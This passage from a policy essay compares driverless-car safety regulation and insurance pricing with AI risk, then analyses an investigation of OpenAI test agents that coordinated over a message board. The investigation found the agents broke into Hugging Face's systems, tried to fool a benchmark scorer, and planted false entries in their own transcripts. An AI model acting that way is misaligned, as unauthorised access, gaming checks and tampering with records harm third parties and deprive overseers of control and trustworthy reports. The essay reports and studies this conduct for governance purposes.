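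Leveson's objection is therefore strongest where the manufacturer writes the case and nobody else has to read it. The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced, comes close to that. NHTSA would see a case only if it asked, and the bill doesn't require the case to include an independent review or indicators to watch after release. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, objects that manufacturers could certify their own safety claims without independent verification. Under the 1958 agreement, by contrast, the manufacturer has to persuade an authority before it can sell the car.

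## How insurers treat driverless cars and general-purpose AI

Insurers also have to judge whether a system is safe enough, and they lose money when they misjudge. They have started to price the risk of driverless cars, though with less data than they would like. Many are removing coverage for general-purpose AI from ordinary business policies.

### What an insurer needs before setting a price

A premium starts from the expected loss:

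expected loss = exposure × claims per unit of exposure × average cost of a claim.

If a taxi fleet drives 10 million miles a year, with one injury claim per million miles averaging $30,000 (invented figures), its expected loss is $300,000 a year. To calculate this, the insurer needs a unit of exposure that tracks the risk, such as miles, and enough past claims to estimate how often claims occur and how much they cost. It then sets the premium by adding an amount for expenses, profit and bad years.

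How much an insurer adds to premiums to cover bad years depends on whether claims are independent. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year, so it expects 100 claims costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the number typically varies by about ten from year to year, and a year with more than 130 would be very rare. If instead a single event with a 1% chance of happening in a year would trigger a claim on every policy, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion when the event happens.

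Insurers therefore also need to know the worst case. They put a limit on each policy, but in this example 10,000 modest limits add up to the $1 billion. They can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but reinsurers have to worry about the same event.

Human drivers suit actuarial pricing very well because insurers have decades of data on claims per mile, drivers mostly crash separately, and a crash rarely involves more than a few cars. Exposure for driverless fleets is also measured in miles, but insurers have much less claims history for them. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that over 90% of Waymo's miles in the data came from three metropolitan areas, that the next city will have different streets, and that every software release can change the risk.

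When data are limited, actuaries estimate a city's claim rate with a weighted average. They multiply the city's own rate by a credibility weight Z, multiply the average rate for all cities by 1 − Z, and add the two. Z is w/(w + K), where w is the city's exposure and K is large when chance accounts for most of the variation between cities. If a city has 2 claims per million miles, the fleet averages 4 across all cities, and Z is 0.3, the estimated rate is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4 claims per million miles.

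Jang applied a version of this to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. Each city's own data got a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half the estimate came from elsewhere even in the city with the most data. Jang also tried giving more influence to cities with similar streets, but calculated that detecting whether this helps would take about twelve cities, and the data covered four. The usual starting assumptions gave predictions for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose tighter assumptions. An insurer quoting for a first fleet in Boston would have to make a similar judgment about how much cities differ.

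### Eleven claims in 25.3 million miles

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published the best-known study of insurance claims involving driverless cars in 2024. It covers 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers counted third-party liability claims, in which another party seeks compensation from Waymo. These claims mostly reflect crashes that somebody blames on the car, whereas Waymo's crash rates count crashes regardless of fault.

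Swiss Re supplied two human baselines from its insurance data: one for all drivers in the ZIP codes where Waymo drove, and one for only recent car models with modern driver assistance, so that Waymo isn't credited with outperforming older cars. Jang gives the claim counts and reductions, and the expected counts can be calculated from these by division.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected with all human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against recent models |
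|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | 90% |

With only two claims, the estimate is imprecise. An exact Poisson interval around that count runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 71% to 99%. Even 71% would be a large improvement, and the crash studies by Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also indicate an improvement.

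Insurance claims have a clear advantage over the crash reports in those studies because Waymo writes its own crash narratives but can't control whether a person hit by one of its cars files a claim.

Swiss Re co-wrote the study with Waymo staff, so it was not an independent audit, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind Swiss Re's baselines. A reinsurer also gains if driverless fleets become a large new market. It would lose money if it priced cover using figures that understated the risk, which is some reason to trust its work, but publishing a study does not commit it to any price.

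### What a claims record leaves out

Insurers hear about a failure when it causes a loss. Like crash rates, claims therefore miss dangerous acts that cause no loss, such as Waymo's school-bus violations.

Car insurers consider human drivers' speeding tickets as well as their claims, and charge more after a ticket because decades of data show that people with tickets crash more often. Nobody has the data to estimate how many injuries a driverless fleet will cause after a dozen citations involving school buses, or to tell whether a software update makes those citations irrelevant. An underwriter could still ask the company for its citations and recall filings, and could refuse cover near schools until the company shows that a repair works.

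The count includes some payments that are weak evidence about safety. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay for many reasons besides responsibility. For example, an insurer may pay a small claim because fighting it can cost more. The count also misses injured people who never file a claim.

Claims can also take years to resolve. In the case of Naibel Benavides Leon, more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict.

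### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it, killing Benavides and injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that he was supposed to supervise, so the car was not driverless.

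In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement.

An award of this size can cancel out the savings from a very low rate of claims. If an injury claim costs $30,000 on average, the 23 or so claims that Waymo's cars avoided in the Swiss Re study would have cost about $690,000. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles to save the $42.6 million in compensation, and almost 9 billion to save the full $243 million.

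An insurer might not have to pay all of the $243 million, because Florida generally doesn't let companies insure themselves against punitive damages for their own misconduct. But the remaining $42.6 million is still far more than an ordinary driver's policy would pay or most drivers could afford. When responsibility moves from millions of drivers to a few wealthy companies, the number of claims can fall by 90% without the total cost falling nearly as much.

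Under Florida law, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so Tesla's average crash rate would not have settled the case. The plaintiffs named three missing features: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

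The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues in Tesla's defense that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, since the driver, McGee, was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. It warns that manufacturers will abandon features that save lives if each one exposes them to damages like those awarded in this case. The argument is reasonable for automatic braking, where greater caution also means more false alarms, but much weaker for a camera that checks the driver's attention.

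The main trade association for American home, car and business insurers joined the brief, which warns of "astronomical and unpredictable liability". Unpredictability is the more serious problem for insurers, because they can set premiums to cover enormous awards if they know roughly how often juries will make them.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The final cost could therefore be anything from nothing to the full $243 million.

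### How insurers are excluding AI

Most businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which pays when they accidentally injure someone or damage property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", such as libel. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk company that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. (The company is unrelated to the organisation behind ISO 21448.) *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of each. The examples are illustrative.

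| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot gives wrong wiring advice and a house burns down |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The chatbot falsely calls a customer a thief |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed-operations cover | A manual written by AI leaves out a safety step and a buyer loses a finger |

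The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute". According to the National Law Review, it bars coverage for any claim attributable to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", no matter who used it. The exclusion applies however unlikely the harm is, so in car insurance it would exclude Waymo's cars despite their low injury rate. Courts may not enforce it as broadly as it is written, because they interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, and a definition of AI that includes predictive text could be disputed.

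It is hard to tell how much cover has disappeared so far. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Filing a form with state regulators allows an insurer to use it but does not show that the insurer has done so. AIG, for instance, says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited, while Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the exclusions as in force.

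For now, more insurance policies leave AI unmentioned than exclude it. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is covered by policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers charged nothing extra for this risk because they hadn't considered it when they wrote the policies.

### Why one model can produce many claims

Suppose an AI scribe, a program that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, invents a line in a patient's notes. The doctor misses the error, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. This looks like an ordinary malpractice claim, and the doctor's insurer would probably pay if the policy has no AI exclusion.

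But thousands of clinics may use the same scribe. If an update makes it drop the word "not" from some sentences, they will all start getting false notes on the same day. Each clinic's insurer may think it has covered a separate small risk. All the clinics could also sue the company that sold the scribe, whose single policy would have to cover every loss.

Even a weak connection between claims can ruin the arithmetic. With n policies, each with a chance p of a claim, the typical swing in the number of claims is

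√( n p (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ),

where ρ measures how strongly claims on different policies go together, from 0 for independent claims to 1 for claims that always coincide. For the 10,000 policies described earlier, the swing is about 10 claims when ρ is 0 and about 100 when ρ is just 0.01. The insurer expects only 100 claims in the first place.

Selling more policies normally makes the swing smaller relative to the expected total. If claims were independent, the swing on a million policies would be only 1% of the expected total, but with a correlation between claims (ρ) of 0.01, it stays at about 100% however many policies the insurer sells.

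Driverless cars also share software, but the damage has physical limits. Each car has to reach the hazard before it can cause a crash, people usually notice a crash, and one operator can ground the fleet. A developer can also withdraw a model quickly, but the false notes may have gone unnoticed for months, and they stay in the patients' records until someone finds them.

One failure can also produce claims on several kinds of policy, such as professional liability, cyber, and cover for directors sued by shareholders. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of insurance.

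General-purpose AI also lacks a good unit for measuring exposure. A million requests for recipes carry less risk than one agent with access to a company's bank account, so an insurer can't charge by the query alone. Past claims are scarce and may be misleading. RAND found that misinformation accounts for most AI incidents while intellectual property disputes dominate the lawsuits, so court records are a poor guide to what goes wrong. Developers also replace their models in less time than most injury claims take to reach a verdict.

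Nobody has a convincing estimate of the worst case either. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies going public have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, but the warning may still carry some weight, since Anthropic would presumably rather tell investors that it was fully insured.

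### The cover that businesses can buy

The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from errors by AI models, Hindustan Times reports. Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, but even if liabilities were $10 billion, Munich Re's limit would cover 0.5% of them. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

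Smaller businesses have more choice. The American insurer Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy will cover losses from agents that exceed their authority, expose data or run up huge usage bills. It will also cover some claims for injury and property damage.

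Some AI policies cover only the model and purpose that the customer has declared, which gives the model something like an operating domain. Under such a policy, a hospital that insured an AI scribe would have no cover if a nurse asked the scribe to work out a dose. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read literally, that could exclude almost any large neural network. Bloomberg Law notes that even Anthropic says developers can't fully control a model's outputs.

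With so few past claims, underwriters often run simulations to estimate how likely errors are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers put 3,000 realistic enquiries to a shop's customer-service model and it makes 6 errors that would each cost $500. If the shop gets 100,000 enquiries a year, the expected loss is

(6 / 3,000) × 100,000 × $500 = $100,000 a year.

Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by roughly a factor of two or three in either direction, from about $37,000 to $218,000. An insurer can allow for this uncertainty by charging towards the upper end.

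The same test is nearly useless for estimating the risk of a rare disaster. If none of the 3,000 answers would have caused a $1 million loss, then by the 3/n rule such losses could still happen as often as once in 1,000 enquiries, or 100 times a year. Insurers can use simulated testing to price common, low-cost mistakes. For rare, expensive ones, they have to rely on a low policy limit and on the policyholder's own precautions. The testers must also guess what real customers will ask.

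An insurer can make a system safer even with a small policy if it first demands changes, such as requiring a person to approve payments. But the insurer's potential loss is capped at the policy limit. If that limit is $50 million, the insurer has good reason to check for failures that would cost $5 million, but no extra financial reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

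Insurance can also discourage people from reporting problems. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances deny executives liability cover on the basis of a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. He meant this to help enforce the agreement. But executives could protect themselves either by fixing the problem or by making sure nobody writes it down, which is often cheaper than fixing it.

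### Cyber insurance as a precedent

An AI exclusion lets an insurer keep selling the rest of a policy, as another article in the National Law Review explains. An insurer that left its old policies unchanged would cover AI risks it never charged for, and one that refused every customer who uses AI would soon have few left. Exclusions are therefore poor evidence that AI is especially dangerous, though they do show that insurers can't tell how dangerous it is.

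The exclusions for AI may also be an ordinary stage in the growth of a new market. General policies once covered losses from computer attacks because nothing excluded them. Insurers then added exclusions, and later sold separate cyber policies that they could price. The Munich Re and Cowbell policies suggest that AI insurance is developing in the same way. Competition should help, since an insurer willing to price the risk can win customers from one that excludes it.

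Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is also pressing insurers not to exclude AI. Nick Studer, who heads its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh acts for the buyers, so it would object to exclusions whether or not anyone could price the risk.

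The two readings are compatible, because markets often begin with risks that nobody can price yet. Cyber insurance became a large business without ever covering its worst case. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread across the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, later told its members to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. This precedent is encouraging for everyday AI errors, which will produce enough claims for insurers to learn from, but less so for correlated disasters.

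### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop, with taxpayers paying for losses above a certain level. The US has had one for terrorism since 2002, because insurers stopped covering it after the attacks of September 2001. A backstop would cap insurers' losses, so they could sell more cover. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants government action to build an insurance market, arguing that insurance would speed up the use of AI.

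The main objection is that developers will take fewer precautions if someone else pays for the worst outcomes. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes a similar argument that AI developers should not be shielded from liability, because the threat of having to pay makes them manage their risks. The comparison with terrorism is weak here, because the owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack, while a developer decides what to build and when to release it.

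*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies jointly own an insurer. Because their own money would be at risk, the companies would enforce standards, review each other's incidents and share safety research. American nuclear operators already have a version of this, in which the owners of other reactors must help pay after a serious accident at one.

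AI companies know more about their systems than any outside underwriter, and if they insured each other through a pool, each would have a reason to stop a careless competitor. But the pool would have only a handful of members, whereas the nuclear industry's covers dozens of reactors. The companies also use similar training methods, so a single flaw could lead to claims against several of them at once, when the others would have to pay. A government that covered losses beyond the pool could charge the companies a fee to give them some reason to be careful, but like insurers, it would lack the claims history needed to set the fee.

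## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

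Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced five days later that its own models were involved. Hugging Face also published a technical account in July. Two reports followed on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one jointly by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the joint report was 91.

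### Three investigators and six days on site

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigate its agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and they spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

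OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, what reasoning they wrote, how they cooperated, whether they hid anything, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material the investigators saw came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how its staff had handled the incident, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

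Those exclusions matter because there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI reports that agents began leaving each other messages in May, and that an internal team noticed some of this activity around the end of the month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents taking the same kind of test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

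An inquiry into the Tempe crash on similar terms would have covered the software's behaviour in the six seconds before impact. It would have left out Uber's removal of the second operator and its rare checks of the camera footage, which were the subject of some of the NTSB's most useful findings.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the joint report. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell what they would have written without that worry.

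### Finding the missing transcripts

The investigators worked with a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and with a collection of transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

At first OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They found transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

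In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged collection. METR concludes that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because at 95% confidence the true share could be as low as 94.6%. Some transcripts also have gaps, so METR estimates its coverage of the agents' activity on the board at a bit over 90%.

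The investigators did not learn until their third visit, with the fuller records, that agents had planted false entries in their own transcripts. They found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, but they acknowledge that more ambitious tampering might leave no trace.

Crash investigators rarely have to ask whether the car altered its own recordings. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had taken control of the system that held it, so they could have altered the messages too. METR thinks it unlikely that they did but cannot rule it out. In Tempe, investigators checked Uber's data against Volvo's separate recorders. Hugging Face's records gave OpenAI a similar check, because Hugging Face had independently found traces of OpenAI's systems in the attack. A developer could prepare for the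 next incident by copying every transcript, as it is written, to a system the agents can't reach.

Even complete records would have been too long for three people to read. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average transcript was 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read each one and about a hundred working years to read all 1,300 or so.

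The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Having another developer's model repeat part of the work would have been a useful check.

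### What the agents were trying to achieve

METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer, the program that marks the agents' answers, rather than at stealing the answers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software, and some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They were looking for something at Hugging Face that would help them fool it.

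OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions, and Fortune (2026) gives a similar account of the July findings. The difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the solutions better would stop agents from copying them but would do little to stop agents from tricking the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report without penalty that a task cannot be done, would do more to prevent that.

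METR's figures support its reading only weakly. The investigators had AI models label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. The models labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so most were interested in both. They labelled understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and the two groups would be equal if a quarter of those 60 agents belonged in the other group.

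The agents' actions are better evidence than their written reasoning, which may not have been honest. The agents kept searching after they could produce an answer, and an agent that only wanted an answer would have had no reason to do that.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence of motive. The agents wrote theirs before they acted, and apparently not for an investigator, whereas the operator in Tempe gave her account after the crash and a log contradicted it. According to METR, OpenAI also tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which reduces the pressure on them to learn to disguise their reasoning. A search found no agents that had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer.

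But a model can leave out what influenced it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. So if an agent writes about something, that is fair evidence that it took it into account, but investigators can't conclude much from an omission.

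This makes some of METR's findings much firmer than others. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That is strong evidence against the suggestion in Fortune's July article that the models may not have considered the work cheating. METR's finding that agents rarely wrote about deceiving humans is weaker evidence, because it relies on the absence of such passages, and the AI reader may have missed some.

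An agent's immediate goal also doesn't explain why the model went to such lengths. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be persistent, and messages from other agents. The evidence for the first factor is good. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

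OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the rules, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on. Those rewards are a plausible cause, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI's own reviews, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to study training. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaves better, but this could be very expensive for a model of this size.

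### Whether a run can be replayed

Police restaged the Tempe crash, and Volvo simulated it. In principle, investigators can do much better with an AI model, because they can copy it, start it from any point in a transcript, change one detail and run it a thousand times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 copies join an attack when the task is impossible and 5 of 100 join when it can be solved. That difference would be better evidence of the cause than anything the agents wrote.

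An exact replay is harder. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point soon diverge. Hugging Face has also repaired its systems, and nobody could let the agents attack the real company again, so investigators would have to build a convincing copy of the systems as they were before the repairs.

They would also need a large number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in its tests. Suppose any one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. Among 30,000 agents, at least one will do so about 95% of the time, and hundreds of others can then join it. An investigator who replays a single agent 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it start one.

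METR and Redwood could not try any of this on the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution and preserves the evidence, but only OpenAI can decide when an investigator may examine it.

OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the original. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like Uber when it simulated the Tempe crash, OpenAI was testing its fixes on the failure that had prompted them.

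### Comparison with a statutory inquiry

The NTSB has legal powers that METR and Redwood lacked:

| | NTSB crash investigation | METR and Redwood investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI |
| Access to evidence | Can subpoena records and witnesses | Could ask OpenAI for data and interviews |
| Examining the system | Can inspect and test the vehicle | Could not run the main model |
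| Publication | The board decides, within legal limits on trade secrets | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Cause | A formal probable cause, with contributing factors | Answers to the seven questions |
| Recommendations | Public, with the status of each one tracked | No formal recommendations; OpenAI wrote its own plan |

These powers would have made the most difference to the investigation's scope. OpenAI's stated cause covers the test, the model and the agents' messages, but omits the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the return to testing on 7 July. OpenAI describes both elsewhere in its report and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The NTSB named Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor in its formal finding, and Uber could not omit it.

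The NTSB also bars lawyers and insurers from representing the parties to an investigation. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its findings and to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often hire experts to assist their lawyers after a security breach, partly because this may let them keep the experts' work confidential in a lawsuit.

But legal powers would not have solved every problem. The NTSB still depended on Uber's data in Tempe, and investigators with a subpoena would still have had to work through the agents' long transcripts. Most of the Tempe recommendations are still open despite the tracking. The NTSB also took 20 months, in which time a developer may replace a model several times, while METR and Redwood published six weeks after the attack ended.

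### What developers must report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Under all three laws, whether a model is covered depends on how much computation was used to train it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 55 |
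| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | A similar threshold, for large developers | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

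It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count as a critical safety incident under California's law, which lists four kinds. Two require a death or injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

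The agents planted false records, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether they deceived the developer, so a legal duty to report may depend on a finding about motive that an AI model helped to make.

It is also unclear whether European law covers the attack. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, so a stolen dataset may not qualify. Another reason for doubt is that the main model in the attack was never on the market.

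OpenAI told the public a day after it linked its agents to the attack, sooner than any of the deadlines for a breach of this kind required. But those deadlines depend on when the developer discovers or identifies the incident, and a company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents, and discover them later. If the alert of 27 June had started California's 15-day reporting period, the period would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The activity behind that alert is unlikely to have met the law's definition of an incident, so probably nobody had to report the warnings that were most useful for preventing the attack.

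NHTSA's crash-reporting order for driverless cars works better in this respect, because the duty to report doesn't depend on what the software was trying to do. An equivalent rule for AI could require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers. It would not have covered the activity inside OpenAI's own systems in June unless it also applied to agents that take control of the developer's infrastructure.

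### Proposals for an investigation board

None of these reporting duties creates an investigator like the NTSB. According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies after the attack to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would look for the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. The proposal goes well beyond what OpenAI allowed in August because it includes training, but companies could still refuse.

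Others want a public body. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since the 2010s for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. A board with legal powers could choose its own questions, order a company to preserve a model and its transcripts, and run the experiments that METR and Redwood could not.

The United States has tried a similar board for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created under a 2021 executive order, brought together officials and industry experts to study major breaches. In 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft's security failures. But the board could not subpoena evidence, and some of its members worked for companies with an interest in the findings. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. An AI board would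 be harder to shut down this way if Congress created it and gave its members fixed terms.

One objection is that companies will hide incidents if disclosure leads to a hostile investigation. METR's caution in drafting shows that the worry is real. But it is a stronger objection to investigations by invitation than to a board with legal powers, because a company that must cooperate cannot punish a critical investigator by refusing access next time. Congress could also bar the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, as it does with NTSB reports. Companies could still fail to report incidents, so the board would need penalties for concealment and protection for employees who speak up.

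Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A detailed report could reveal valuable training methods or teach criminals how to repeat an attack. The NTSB handles trade secrets under rules that restrict what it can publish, and an AI board could do the same. Unlike in OpenAI's arrangement, the board would decide what to leave out.

Finding qualified staff may be harder. Many of the people who understand these models work for the companies that build them, and a government board would struggle to match their pay. The board would also need a lot of computing power, since three people used about $400,000 worth in six days. It could help to let the company's engineers assist in establishing the facts, as Uber's did, while the board alone decides the cause.

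A board could also have too many cases to investigate. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, and most did little harm. If the board had waited for deaths or billion-dollar losses, it would have had no reason to look at OpenAI in June, when an investigation could have prevented the attack. A better threshold would also cover cases in which agents escape their test environment or take control of systems without permission, even when nobody is hurt. The board could then investigate a few of these cases fully and publish brief summaries of the rest, so that other developers could check whether their own agents do the same.

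## Failure-rate estimates and safety cases for general-purpose AI

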